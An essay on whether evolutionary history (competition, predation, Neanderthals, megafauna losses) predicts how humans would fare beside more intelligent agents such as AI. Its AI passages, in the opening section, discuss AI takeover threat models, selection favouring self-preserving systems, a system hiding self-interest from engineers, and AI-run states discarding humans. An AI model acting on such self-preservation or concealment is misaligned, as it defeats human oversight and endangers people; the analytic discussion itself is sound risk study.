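# Does evolutionary history predict cooperation or conflict between humans and other intelligent agents?

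## What would it take for evolutionary history to predict relations with other intelligent agents?

Evolutionary arguments about the human future use the history of life as evidence of how people would fare alongside agents at least as intelligent as they are. People interpret that history differently, as comparisons with gorillas and bees show. Gorillas are far stronger than humans, yet their survival now depends on human decisions. Bees also depend on human decisions, but they pollinate crops, which gives people a reason to protect them.

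The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the gorilla comparison "the gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book about keeping control of advanced machines. In a passage quoted in a 2020 Cato Institute review, he writes that the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, around ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have no future beyond the one that humans "deign to allow". The problem is whether humans could keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. This is a narrower worry than extinction, since gorillas still exist. Some people clear their forests and hunt them, others patrol reserves to keep them alive, and the gorillas have no say in which people prevail. The comparison is about losing control, and it doesn't predict what the party in control will do.

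Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, makes the same argument without the ape comparison. Intelligence gives humans power over other species, and people are trying to build machines more intelligent than themselves, so people will have to keep power indefinitely over things more powerful than they are. By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. He locates the danger in objectives that people write into the machines and specify imperfectly. Evolution therefore supports one premise of his argument, that intelligence brings power over other species, but doesn't show what objectives the machines will have. Even that premise applies only loosely to AI. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats the comparison with other species as suggestive but not conclusive, because humans can steer how they build AI,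 whereas chimpanzees had no control over human evolution.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, trace such comparisons to the novelist Samuel Butler. In 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Writers now also apply evolutionary reasoning to extraterrestrials and to humanity's descendants, whether genetically engineered people or minds that run as software. Any of these agents would be humanity's successor if it took over the leading role humans now have.

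### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when inherited differences affect how many offspring or copies its members leave. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, which Boudry and Friederich adopt as a minimal definition: members of the population vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that caused this difference.

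Selection can turn a population of green and brown beetles brown if they live on brown soil where birds hunt them by sight. This requires that the beetles differ in colour, that birds find the green ones more often, and that offspring inherit their parents' colour. If every beetle were already brown, selection would have no colour difference to act on. If the birds found green and brown beetles equally often, the proportions would change only by chance. And if a beetle's colour came from what it ate as a grub, the brown survivors would have offspring of both colours, and each generation would start again from the same mixture.

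Fitness is the expected number of offspring or copies that an organism or system leaves. It is an average over what was likely to happen to an organism of that kind in that environment, so if lightning kills one of two identical twins, the dead twin was no less fit than the living one. Biologists also use a broader measure, inclusive fitness, which counts the help an individual gives to the reproduction of relatives. It explains why a social insect may die defending its nest, because the relatives it saves are likely to carry the same genes. Selection for helping relatives for this reason is called kin selection.

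Small differences in fitness compound quickly. Suppose one variant leaves 1.1 copies of itself per generation, its rival leaves exactly 1, and the fitter variant begins as 1 per cent of the population. The ratio of the fitter variant to its rival starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. After *n* generations it is 1.1ⁿ/99, so the two are equally common after about 48 generations. After another 48, the rival is down to about 1 per cent of the population.

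Whether the rival dies out depends on its actual numbers rather than its share of the total. If food and space are unlimited, a rival population of 990 is still 990 after all 96 generations, because each member has replaced itself every time, though it is now a small part of a much larger total. If the environment can hold only 1,000 individuals, the same fitness advantage leaves the rival with about ten. A shared limit turns one party's success into the other's disappearance, and much of the disagreement about humans and their possible successors depends on whether they would share such a limit.

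Fitness also measures reproductive success, not quality of life. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals on Earth, according to Boudry and Friederich. By this measure, cattle have benefited greatly from living with a more intelligent species, but few people would be reassured to hear that humans faced a similar future.

Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection do not require DNA or even living things, and they apply whatever does the selecting. Dog breeding meets them as fully as predation does: the dogs vary, the breeder lets some of them reproduce, and the pups resemble their parents. Breeders have produced meek, obedient dogs, with traits that would serve a wild animal badly, and they have also produced fighting dogs. Selection is human-controlled when people decide which variants to copy and change, and its results then depend on what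 those people want. It is uncontrolled when variants spread according to their own success at being copied. Because both kinds of selection can meet the three conditions, knowing that something evolves by natural selection in this minimal sense is not enough to predict whether it will be docile or aggressive.

### How species affect one another

Ecologists classify relations between two species by how each affects the other's fitness. A species gains or loses if its fitness is higher or lower than it would have been without the other.

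| Relation | Effect on one species | Effect on the other | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Loss | Loss | Two kinds of tree shading each other |
| Predation and parasitism | Gain | Loss | Wolf and deer; tapeworm and host |
| Mutualism | Gain | Gain | Bee and flowering plant |
| One-sided benefit | Gain | None | Orchid growing on a tree branch |
| One-sided harm | None | Loss | Elephant and the seedlings it tramples |
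| No effect | None | None | Desert lizard and deep-sea fish |

The same two species can fit more than one row. Where hunters kill gorillas for meat, humans are predators. Where farmers clear forest for fields, the two species compete for land, though so unequally that the relation is close to one-sided harm. Where tourists pay to see gorillas and the money pays for guards, the relation begins to look like mutualism, and the gorilla's position is much like the bee's. A wild bee that pollinates nothing people eat is in much the same position as a gorilla that brings in no tourist money. So the gorilla and bee comparisons differ less in the animals than in whether the stronger party benefits from keeping the weaker one alive.

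One-sided harm deserves more attention than it usually gets in this debate. An elephant can harm seedlings without any hostility toward them. Arguments that a more capable agent would have no reason to hate or hunt humans therefore apply to predation but not to this kind of harm.

The table covers effects, but most hopes about other intelligent agents are about conduct, and people often confuse tolerance, cooperation and altruism. Tolerance means that one party leaves another alive and largely undisturbed, whether or not either gains from it. Cooperation means that each party does something that benefits the other, and it lasts when both gain from the exchange. Altruism, in the biologist's sense, means helping another in a way that reduces one's own fitness. None of these requires a kind intention. A bee, for example, visits a flower for food and pollinates it by accident. As Boudry and Friederich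 note, altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions, such as kinship or the likelihood that help will be returned. Tolerance requires much less, perhaps only that the weaker party is not in the way or that removing it is more trouble than it is worth.

Microbes show that a form of life can survive without the care of the more complex organisms around it. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion piece, points out that bacteria and other single-celled organisms persisted after plants and animals evolved. Some went on living much as before, and others moved into new habitats, such as the guts of animals. For most of that time, nothing on Earth knew that bacteria existed. They survived because large organisms filled new niches and left many of the old ones open. The piece offers a similar hope for humans, who need oxygen and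 organic food where machines do not, and who might keep the Earth while the machines mine the outer planets.

That hope needs two qualifications. First, single-celled life persisted as an enormous and varied group, which is no guide to the fate of any one species within it, and humanity is a single species. Second, different needs protect the weaker party only to the extent that they differ. Machines do not eat, but like people they use energy, land and materials.

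### Three ways of arguing from evolution to the future

People who appeal to evolution in this debate do one of three things, often without saying which. They count how past encounters ended, identify the mechanisms that produced those outcomes, or ask how selection affects the new agents themselves. Any one of these approaches can fail even if the other two succeed.

Counting treats the new encounter as one more draw from a set of past cases, the reference class, and estimates the odds from how often each outcome occurred in that set. For this to work, cases must be included regardless of how they ended, and species that vanished without leaving fossils or descendants are easy to miss. The cases must also resemble the new one in whatever affected the outcome. Suppose humans settle a region with a thousand other species, fifty of which need the same land or food as the settlers. Thirty of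 those fifty die out, and all the other species survive. The risk of extinction is 3 per cent across all the species, but 60 per cent among those that competed with the settlers. Both figures are correct, and counting alone cannot determine which applies to a newcomer. The past cases are also not fully independent. Humans were the stronger party in every known encounter between a species with advanced technology and one without it, so even a thousand such encounters are in some respects a single case.

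An argument from mechanisms doesn't require odds. To make one, we identify what caused past encounters to end as they did, then check whether the same cause is present in the new case and whether anything there outweighs it. People protect bees because pollination is valuable and expensive to replace. If a cheap machine could pollinate crops, that reason would be gone, however many centuries it had held. The argument therefore needs a cause that biologists have established, not just a plausible story told after the event, and that cause must work without the parts of biology that the new agents lack. Kin selection, for instance, works through shared genes, so it wouldn't apply to agents without genes.

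A Scientific American article makes an argument of this type that points towards conflict. It describes two states run by AI, in which people no longer contribute anything to the economy. One state devotes itself to satisfying its people's every wish. The other spends less on its humans and more on resources and technology, grows more powerful, perhaps takes over its neighbour, and may eventually dispense with its own humans too. Ordinary competition could produce this outcome without malice, but only if humans are purely an expense and the two states cannot restrain each other by treaty or force. If either condition fails, the conclusion no longer follows, which is why the article advises people to stay economically relevant.

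The remaining approach looks at how selection shapes the agents' own dispositions before they meet anyone. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, reasoned this way when he said, in a remark that Boudry and Friederich quote, that if people programmed advanced AI incorrectly, natural selection would favour systems that "prioritize their own survival above all else". This reasoning requires that the agents form a population that meets Lewontin's conditions, that there are enough rounds of copying for differences to accumulate, and that the disposition in question raises the number of copies. Whether it does so depends on who controls the copying. If engineers discard every system that shows signs of self-interest, then self-interest lowers fitness, unless a system can hide it. Whether today's AI systems meet the conditions is disputed. Even if they don't, a machine might protect itself and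 gather resources simply because those are useful steps towards almost any goal.

How much each approach can predict depends on the agent. There are no encounters with extraterrestrials to count. But they would very probably be products of natural selection, or of design by something that was, and Boudry and Friederich think it plausible that they would share human vices such as competitiveness and a hunger for dominance, unless they had completely left their evolutionary origins behind. A civilisation able to cross interstellar space might well have been able to do that. Russell compares the arrival of superintelligent AI to that of a superior alien civilisation, except that AI is much more likely to come and people have some say over it. That influence makes AI the hardest case to predict from the record, because no species in the record had comparable influence over the design of its rival.

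Descendants of humans would start with human motives, both good and bad. How those motives then changed would depend partly on how fast the descendants reproduced. A variant with a 10 per cent reproductive advantage takes about 48 generations to rise from 1 per cent of the population to half. Those generations would last about 1,200 years for people with engineered genes who still had children at the usual age, and about seven weeks for minds running as software that copied themselves once a day.

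## How often does competition between species end in extinction?

Competition lowers the fitness of both species, but they may still coexist for millions of years. Ecologists can reliably get one species to eliminate another in a laboratory tube, but they find it much harder to name a species that died out in the wild because a competitor took its food or space.

### Gause's experiments with *Paramecium*

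The standard demonstration comes from the Russian biologist G. F. Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). He used *Paramecium*, a genus of single-celled pond organisms that eat bacteria. He stocked each small glass tube with twenty *Paramecium caudatum*, twenty of the smaller *Paramecium aurelia*, or twenty of each. Every day he gave each tube the same dose of one kind of bacterium. He also drew off a tenth of the liquid, counted the *Paramecium* in it and threw it away.

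Grown alone, each species multiplied until it reached the limit of its daily food supply, then levelled off. Grown together, both species increased for about eight days, until they were eating all the available food. After that, *P. aurelia* kept increasing while *P. caudatum* declined. Gause repeated the experiment in a cleaner medium, and one species again entirely displaced the other. Neither species eats the other. *P. aurelia* won because it multiplied faster and grew more on the same food.

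Ecologists call it competitive exclusion when one species disappears because another uses the same limiting resources more effectively. According to the competitive exclusion principle, two species that live in the same way on the same limited resources cannot both persist indefinitely.

Which species wins can depend on small details of the environment. The bacterium that Gause used as food gave off waste that slowed *P. caudatum*. Without that bacterium, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia*, but *P. aurelia* was better at withstanding the waste that built up in a crowded tube, so either could win depending on which advantage mattered more. When Gause grew *P. caudatum* with a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*, the two coexisted. The textbook summary in Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* attributes this to their different diets, since *P. bursaria* fed mainly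 on yeast cells and *P. caudatum* mainly on floating bacteria.

### When two competitors can both survive

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra had already written equations for this kind of contest. Let N₁ and N₂ be the numbers of the two species. The carrying capacity, K, is the number at which a species levels off when it lives alone, and r is its growth rate when it is rare. The overlap α₁₂ is the amount of species 1's room that one member of species 2 takes up. If α₁₂ is 0.5, two members of species 2 cost species 1 as much as one extra member of its own. The overlap α₂₁ measures the effect of species 1 on species 2 in the same way. The equations are:

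dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

The expression in each bracket is the room a species has left. The population grows when that number is positive and shrinks when it is negative.

To see whether species 1 survives, suppose that it has almost vanished and that species 2 has reached its carrying capacity. Species 1 then has room equal to K₁ − α₁₂K₂, so it recovers if K₁ exceeds α₁₂K₂. Likewise, species 2 recovers if K₂ exceeds α₂₁K₁. If both can recover, they coexist, and species 1 settles at (K₁ − α₁₂K₂) / (1 − α₁₂α₂₁). If only one can recover, it excludes the other. If neither can, the species with a sufficient head start excludes the other.

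Three cases show how much depends on the overlap:

| K₁ and K₂ | Overlap in each direction | Species 1 settles at | Species 2 settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 0.5 | 67 | 67 |
| 300 and 100 | 0.5 | 300 | 0 |
| 300 and 100 | 0.2 | 292 | 42 |

In the second case the carrying capacity of species 1 has risen, perhaps because a disease that limited it has disappeared. Species 1 has not become hostile, and each of its members takes no more from species 2 than before. But at its new carrying capacity, species 1 takes up 150 units of species 2's room, and species 2 has only 100, so species 2 dies out. If the overlap were 0.2, species 1 would take up only 60 units and species 2 would survive at about 42, half the 83 it would reach if both carrying capacities were 100.

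When the overlap, α, is the same in both directions, the weaker species survives as long as its competitor's carrying capacity is less than 1/α times its own. At an overlap of 0.5, it can survive against a competitor with nearly twice its carrying capacity, and at 0.2, nearly five times. At an overlap of 1, the species with the lower carrying capacity goes extinct, however small the difference.

Gause's two species were almost exactly at that limit. He estimated carrying capacities, in units of volume, of 105 for *P. aurelia* and 64 for *P. caudatum*, and calculated that a given volume of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as the same volume of *P. aurelia*. Multiplying 64 by 1.64 gives 105, so neither species has an advantage in these equations. The daily sampling decided the contest, because each time Gause removed a tenth of both populations, *P. aurelia* grew back faster and took some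 of the food that *P. caudatum* had been eating. If we add that loss to the equations, the populations that the two species can sustain alone fall to about 96 and 56, and *P. caudatum* would need about 58 to survive. Because the two species overlapped completely in what they ate, a small difference in how fast they replaced their losses was enough to eliminate one of them.

The overlaps are fixed in the equations, but Gause found that they changed even in a glass tube. For the first few days, *P. caudatum* grew slightly better with its competitor than alone, apparently because the competitor thinned out bacteria that were too dense for it. The competitor began to harm it only as food ran short.

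The condition for coexistence means that each species must limit its own growth more than it limits the other's. An extra member of species 1 slows the growth of its own species in proportion to 1/K₁ and that of species 2 in proportion to α₂₁/K₂. Species 2 can recover only if 1/K₁ is larger, and the same applies to species 1 with the roles reversed. The ecologist Peter Chesson developed this into a general theory, in which competitors can coexist if their niches, meaning the conditions and resources they live on, differ enough to outweigh any difference in overall competitive ability. The more similar their niches, the more evenly matched the species must be to coexist.

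Natural habitats offer far more niches than a tube does. Gause gave the example of closely related terns that live in one community but occupy somewhat different niches, each with the advantage in its own. He deliberately removed that variety from his tubes to watch one species displace another, so his results show what happens when niches overlap completely, but not how often they do.

### What introduced species have done

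People have carried many species to places those species could not have reached unaided. These introductions bring together species with no shared history, often on a known date, and ecologists can observe the result.

Davis (2003) concluded in *Biotic Globalization* that competition from introduced species is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction among long-established residents, either worldwide or in most local communities, compared with habitat loss and interactions between levels of the food chain, such as predation.

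Plants provide the clearest test, because very few of them eat one another. *Species invasions and extinction* (Sax and Gaines, 2008) reports that on oceanic islands, the number of established foreign plant species almost exactly matches the number of native ones. Competition from the newcomers has caused few native extinctions, so the number of plant species on these islands has roughly doubled. But introduced predators have eliminated many native island animals. Sax and Gaines also reviewed all documented vertebrate extinctions linked to invasive species, and The New York Times (2008) reported that introduced predators such as foxes, cats and rats accounted for four-fifths of them. Sax explained that "if you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives". A competitor usually has an advantage in only some of the places where its rival lives, as Gause's work would suggest.

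A larger count may seem to contradict this. In *Alien versus native species as drivers of recent extinctions*, Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi (2019) examined 935 species from the Red List, the main international register of threatened species, that have died out since 1500 or survive only in captivity. The experts who compile the register name introduced species as a cause for 261 of the 782 animals and 39 of the 153 plants. Introduced species are the most commonly named cause in both groups, followed by hunting and harvesting.

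However, these figures combine every kind of harm, whether the introduced species ate the victim, infected it or took its food. For example, people released the rosy wolfsnail across the South Pacific to control a pest, but it ate native snails instead and probably drove at least 134 species to extinction. If all of those are in the count, this one predator was involved in about half of the animal extinctions linked to introduced species. The plant figure would likewise include plants that introduced animals grazed to extinction. The experts also named, on average, one further cause for each extinction linked to an introduced species, most often hunting and harvesting or agriculture. The register therefore can't be used to calculate a percentage for competition, but nothing in it contradicts Davis's ranking.

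Blackburn and colleagues also counted the extinctions that native species contributed to, and found only 28. Native species were never the only cause, whereas introduced species were the only named cause of 126 extinctions. The researchers suspect that most victims of introduced species had no evolutionary experience of anything like the newcomer.

One of the 28 is a clear case of competition. Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, ate kelp in the North Pacific. Sea urchins already lived in the same waters, but they multiplied after hunters killed the sea otters that ate them, and they consumed much of the kelp. This rise in a competitor's numbers, as in the second row of the table above, helped to destroy the sea cow. A third species, humans, had caused the rise.

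### The exchange of mammals between the Americas

Fossils provide evidence from before the past five centuries. About three million years ago, the Isthmus of Panama joined North and South America, which had been separate for tens of millions of years. Armadillos, porcupines and giant ground sloths went north, while cats, dogs, deer and the ancestors of llamas went south. The mammals from the north did much better. About half of the genera of land mammals now living in South America descend from northern immigrants, while a far smaller share of those in North America descend from southern ones.

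The timing doesn't fit well with palaeontologists' long-held view that this was competitive exclusion on the scale of a continent. South America's own large mammalian predators, relatives of the marsupials, appear to have declined before cats and dogs arrived in large numbers. The climate was also growing cooler and drier, which changed the habitats of both natives and immigrants. Fossils can show that one group dwindled while another spread, but they seldom show whether the newcomers ate the natives, took their food, or moved into places that were already empty.

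Events on this timescale are also a poor guide to the effects of a sudden arrival. Ricciardi (2007), in *Are modern biological invasions an unprecedented form of global change?*, estimates that invasions now occur at rates several orders of magnitude higher than in prehistory. He thinks the ancient exchanges help show what happens when a new kind of animal meets native species with no experience of it, but are of limited use for judging how invasions combine with other environmental pressures.

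### When competitors kill each other

Carnivores kill their competitors as well as using up the resources they share. Palomares and Caro (1999), in *Interspecific Killing among Mammalian Carnivores*, searched the published literature for cases in which one species of carnivore killed another. They counted only killings that someone saw or carcasses that clearly showed the killer, and excluded evidence from diets because a carnivore may have scavenged what it ate. They still found 97 pairs of killer and victim species. The killers came from 27 species and the victims from 54, which is nearly a quarter of all the species in the families they surveyed.

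The share of deaths caused by other carnivores varies widely across studies: 4 per cent among American martens in Ontario, 50 to 76 per cent of known deaths among radio-tracked kit foxes in California, and 68 per cent among young cheetahs in Tanzania.

Hunger explains only part of this. Of 21 killer species with usable records, three never ate their victims and eight sometimes left them uneaten. Killing a competitor leaves more prey for the killer, and the timing suggests that this matters. Two-thirds of the 36 dated encounters in northern countries fell between November and March, when prey is scarce, although tracks in snow also make killings easier to find. Size largely determines which species is in danger. A study by Donadio and Buskirk, described in *Which Carnivores Kill Other Carnivores* (2006), found that competition for food makes attacks more likely but that relative body size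 is "overwhelmingly important". Hunting in groups can let smaller carnivores kill larger ones. The heaviest victim recorded for each solitary species averaged about half the killer's weight, compared with nearly four times the killer's weight for group-living species.

Despite this killing, the species mostly persist. The worst outcome that Palomares and Caro document is local extinction, as when red foxes eliminate arctic foxes from islands and from the edges of their range. More often the weaker species survives in smaller numbers by avoiding the stronger one. Coyotes live in the gaps between wolf territories, and cheetahs avoid places where lions are common. Red foxes share dens with badgers, and researchers who have watched them closely have recorded only a few killings. *Are pumas subordinate carnivores, and does it matter?* describes how an established ranking between large predator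 species reduces the need to fight but limits the lower-ranking species to a narrower niche.

This tolerance is limited, and living near the stronger species still harms the weaker one. Female cheetahs that often had lions nearby raised fewer young over their lifetimes. Tolerance can also break down when the stronger species becomes more common. In some reserves, protection has increased the number of lions and other large carnivores, and cheetahs and African wild dogs have suffered as a result.

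### Could the record be missing extinctions?

The evidence so far suggests that competition drives species extinct less often than predation does. But the method of counting may favour that result, since competition is slow and leaves little evidence. A predator leaves carcasses, while a competitor's victims raise fewer young each year, a decline that an observer may attribute to bad weather or disease. Nobody has assigned a cause to 461 of the 935 extinctions that Blackburn and colleagues examined, and competition could be over-represented among those. The register also cannot include species that died out before anyone described them.

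A bigger difficulty is that extinction can take centuries. Take the two species in the table with an overlap of 0.5, and suppose that species 2 can grow by 10 per cent a year when species 1 is absent. If the carrying capacity of species 1 is 300, species 2 halves about every 14 years once it is rare. If that carrying capacity is 210, just above the threshold of 200 at which species 2 is doomed, species 2 still dies out but halves only about every 140 years. A botanist who visited two centuries after species 1 arrived would find both species alive and might conclude that they could coexist. Ecologists use the term extinction debt for extinctions that past events have made inevitable but that have not yet happened. The delay can be even longer for trees, because mature trees may stand for centuries after their seedlings have stopped surviving.

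Some of these delayed extinctions may never happen. A native species may survive in places that the newcomer cannot use, or evolve to depend on different resources, and the newcomer may decline once a disease or predator begins to attack it. The doubling of plant species on oceanic islands is therefore good evidence that competition seldom eliminates plant species within a century or two, but weak evidence about the next thousand years.

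Competition may have already eliminated the species that overlapped too closely with stronger ones, leaving ecologists to observe only those different enough to coexist. The rarity of extinctions caused by native species therefore doesn't show that their first encounters were harmless. Introduced species provide better evidence about first encounters, and they have caused more extinctions, though mainly through predation.

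The ranking also depends on how people classify causes. When farmers plough up a meadow and a plant dies out, the register lists the cause as agriculture, and ecologists call it habitat loss. But the farmers also competed with the plant by taking land it needed, much as one *Paramecium* took another's bacteria. Agriculture contributed to about a fifth of the plant extinctions in the register. The claim that competition rarely causes extinction is about competition from nonhuman species.

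## What happened when humans and other apes met similar species?

Humans have also met species much like themselves. Those meetings, and the ones between chimpanzees and gorillas, are the closest precedents in evolutionary history for an encounter between two intelligent species. There are only a handful, and most ended long before writing existed.

### Neanderthals and Denisovans

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. Modern humans were in northwestern Europe from around 47,000 years ago, so the two overlapped there for up to 7,000 years. They also interbred. Geneticists date most of the interbreeding to roughly 45,000 to 50,000 years ago, and people whose ancestors lived outside Africa inherit about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals.

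The Denisovans, relatives of the Neanderthals, lived in Asia. They interbred with modern humans too, and some people in New Guinea and the Philippines get several per cent of their DNA from them. But the Denisovans left so few identifiable bones that nobody knows when they died out or how long they lived alongside modern humans. The debate about the causes of extinction is therefore mostly about Neanderthals.

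Neanderthals had survived at least one earlier contact. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* describes DNA that Siberian Neanderthals inherited from relatives of early modern humans around 200,000 years ago. Neanderthals lasted some 160,000 years after that, so the presence of similar people wasn't enough by itself to cause their extinction.

In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (2026), Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues studied DNA from 27 of the last Neanderthals in Belgium and France and looked for signs of modern human ancestors. Each generation breaks inherited stretches of DNA into shorter pieces, so recent interbreeding leaves long ones. If these Neanderthals had mixed with modern humans in Europe, several stretches should have been more than twice as long as the longest one the researchers found. Geneticists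 now have suitable DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, and none shows recent modern human ancestry. By contrast, geneticists have sequenced the genomes of 13 modern humans who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago. All 13 had Neanderthal ancestors, and four had them within the previous ten generations.

Perhaps the children of mixed couples grew up mainly among modern humans. Or perhaps mixing affected only a few local Neanderthal groups, while all later modern humans descended from a population that had mixed early in its expansion. Neither possibility explains why the Neanderthals then disappeared.

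Under the competition explanation, both species needed the same game and shelter, and modern humans made better use of them. The difference could have been small. A reproductive advantage of 3.3 per cent per generation, or about one extra surviving child in every thirty, would take modern humans from 1 per cent of the combined population to 99 per cent in seven thousand years (about 280 generations of 25 years). Slightly warmer clothing might have that effect, and archaeologists would struggle to detect it.

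Neanderthals may also have been too few to last, even without a rival species. In small, isolated groups, relatives mate, harmful mutations build up, and a few years in which hardly any girls are born can wipe out the group. Neanderthals had much less genetic diversity than people have today. However, the best-preserved genome that Bossoms Mesa and colleagues obtained lacks the long identical stretches of DNA left by mating between close relatives, which some Siberian Neanderthals have. Three measures of harmful mutations also showed no significant rise between early and late Neanderthals. This counts against a slow genetic decline, but it doesn't rule out bad luck, or a burden of mutations that Neanderthals had always carried and that became dangerous only when life got harder.

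Rapid swings between cold and mild conditions may have shrunk the Neanderthals' habitat faster than they could adapt. But Neanderthals had already survived several ice ages, so if climate explains their extinction, the last swings must have been worse than earlier ones or have struck a population that was already in trouble.

According to the absorption explanation, Neanderthals interbred with a larger population so often that no separate Neanderthals were left. If the two populations had simply merged, a 2 per cent share of Neanderthal DNA would mean there was one Neanderthal for every 49 modern humans, or somewhat more because natural selection later removed some Neanderthal DNA. *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* (Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues, 2026) simulated the spread of hunter-gatherers and later farmers across the continent.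 The route of the first expansion, the northern limit of the Neanderthals' range and strong reproductive isolation between the two species could together account for how Neanderthal ancestry changes from southeast to northwest. If mixing was that rare, absorption can explain only a small part of the Neanderthals' disappearance.

Humans and Neanderthals rarely interbred, but some six billion people now carry Neanderthal DNA, so there are probably more copies of many Neanderthal genes today than when Neanderthals were alive.

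The evidence can't separate these explanations, partly because the dates are too imprecise. Bones this old are near the limit of radiocarbon dating, and a trace of modern carbon can make a bone look thousands of years too young. Dates for bone tools from Belgium suggest that the two species never overlapped there, in which case competition did not wipe out the Belgian Neanderthals. The causes could also have worked together. Cold might have cut the Neanderthals' numbers and competitors might have kept them from recovering, and the bones and genomes would look much the same whichever did more harm.

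### Did hominin species limit one another?

Neanderthals are a single case, but fossils record many other hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees). If hominin species competed for a limited number of niches, then when many species already existed, new ones should have appeared less often and existing ones should have died out more often.

Van Holstein and Foley (2024) tested both predictions in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*. They combined three databases into a list of 385 fossil occurrences and estimated when each species began and ended, allowing for periods that left few fossils. Then they counted how many species were alive at each time and checked how that number was related to the rates at which species appeared and died out.

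Across all hominins, new species appeared less often when more species were alive. The probability that this link is real and runs in the expected direction was 73 to 82 per cent, depending on how the model treated missing fossils. Extinctions had no clear link to the number of species, which fits the view that climate affected extinctions more than it affected the origin of new species.

In the genus *Homo*, which includes Neanderthals and modern humans, new species appeared more often when there were more hominin species (with a probability of 68 to 84 per cent) and existing ones died out less often (77 to 100 per cent), the reverse of the expected pattern. Van Holstein and Foley know of no other group in which extinctions became rarer as the number of species grew. They suggest that one species with better tools or habits may have replaced several others in quick succession, as *Homo erectus*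 may have done to earlier species and *Homo sapiens* to later ones. Extinctions would then have continued as the number of species fell, producing this pattern.

The extinction result is less certain than a probability of 100 per cent suggests. The highest figures come from the two models that correct for missing fossils, which date the Neanderthals' extinction to about 10,000 years ago, some 30,000 years after their last accepted remains. These models also give later extinction dates for *Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis*, which brings the extinctions closer together in time. Without the corrections, the probability is 77 per cent. With only seven species of *Homo*, a few dates make a large difference. The researchers accept that another cause of clustered extinctions, such as climate, could create the same pattern. They also counted every hominin species alive at a given time, including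 those on different continents that never met.

### The loss of large mammals

Modern humans also met animals far less like them, and many more of those encounters ended in extinction. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, a review of losses over roughly the past 50,000 years, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) report that 46 of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more had died out by the year 1000. These included giant ground sloths and many relatives of the elephant.

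Africa lost about a fifth of its genera of mammals weighing more than about 44 kilograms, a cutoff palaeontologists often use. Eurasia lost a third, North America nearly three-quarters, South America more than four-fifths and Australia almost nine-tenths. Within Eurasia, losses were moderate in southern Asia and heavier in the north.

Researchers have long disputed whether hunting or climate caused the extinctions of large animals. In the Americas and northern Eurasia, many species vanished around the end of the last ice age, when people were spreading and habitats were changing. But Svenning and colleagues find little support for climate as a major cause. A changing climate should have harmed plants and small animals too, but few of those died out. The losses also came at widely different times across regions and affected every type of habitat from the Arctic to the tropics. Diverse communities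 of large animals had persisted for at least 30 million years before these extinctions.

Large mammals breed slowly, so hunters could have wiped them out without killing many each year. Suppose a population can grow by at most 5 per cent a year and hunters kill 7 per cent of it every year. The population shrinks by a little over 2 per cent a year, and 10,000 animals are gone in about four centuries. Few of those kills would leave bones for an archaeologist to find, so hunting could have caused the extinctions even though archaeologists have found few places where people killed these animals.

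The surviving species provide a separate test, because they could have multiplied once their competitors were gone. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructs the past population sizes of 139 surviving species from their genomes. Populations fell in 91 per cent of them, most steeply in the largest species, and declines became widespread on every landmass between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago. The researchers conclude that the spread of *Homo sapiens* explains this better than climate does. That explanation fits the Americas less well, because the declines there came before the oldest widely accepted traces of people, which are only about 23,000 years old.

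Many researchers think large animals fared better in Africa and southern Asia because they had evolved alongside hunting hominins. Large animals elsewhere lacked that experience, and Blackburn and colleagues suspect that most victims of introduced species similarly lacked experience with the newcomers.

People could endanger a species without hunting it. Sabre-toothed cats and dire wolves disappeared along with much of their prey, which humans also hunted. Scavenging birds, large dung beetles and a large vampire bat also died out, probably because they depended on big mammals for food.

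### Chimpanzees and gorillas

Chimpanzees and gorillas share forests across much of central Africa and often eat the same fruit. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) describes encounters between gorillas and a community of about 45 chimpanzees at Loango National Park in Gabon. All nine encounters between 2014 and 2018 were peaceful, and in two of them both species fed in the same tree. In 2019 the chimpanzees attacked twice and killed an infant gorilla each time.

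In February, 18 chimpanzees ran into about five gorillas. A group of the chimpanzees surrounded the silverback, the adult male who leads a gorilla group, and repeatedly jumped down on him and hit him until he retreated with the other gorillas. In December, 27 chimpanzees met seven gorillas. The silverback fled early, and the chimpanzees chased a gorilla mother through the trees until she lost her infant.

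Southern and colleagues doubt that this was ordinary hunting. The chimpanzees screamed and displayed long before the killings, then quickly calmed down. They left the first infant uneaten, and a single female ate most of the second. The attacks looked more like raids on neighbouring chimpanzees, because adult males led them and both took place at the edge of the territory, around the time of a patrol. Fruit was scarce in both months and the two species' diets overlapped heavily, whereas the earlier shared meals took place in April, when the overlap was low. The observers may also have influenced the outcome, since the gorillas were not used to people and the silverback may have fled from them.

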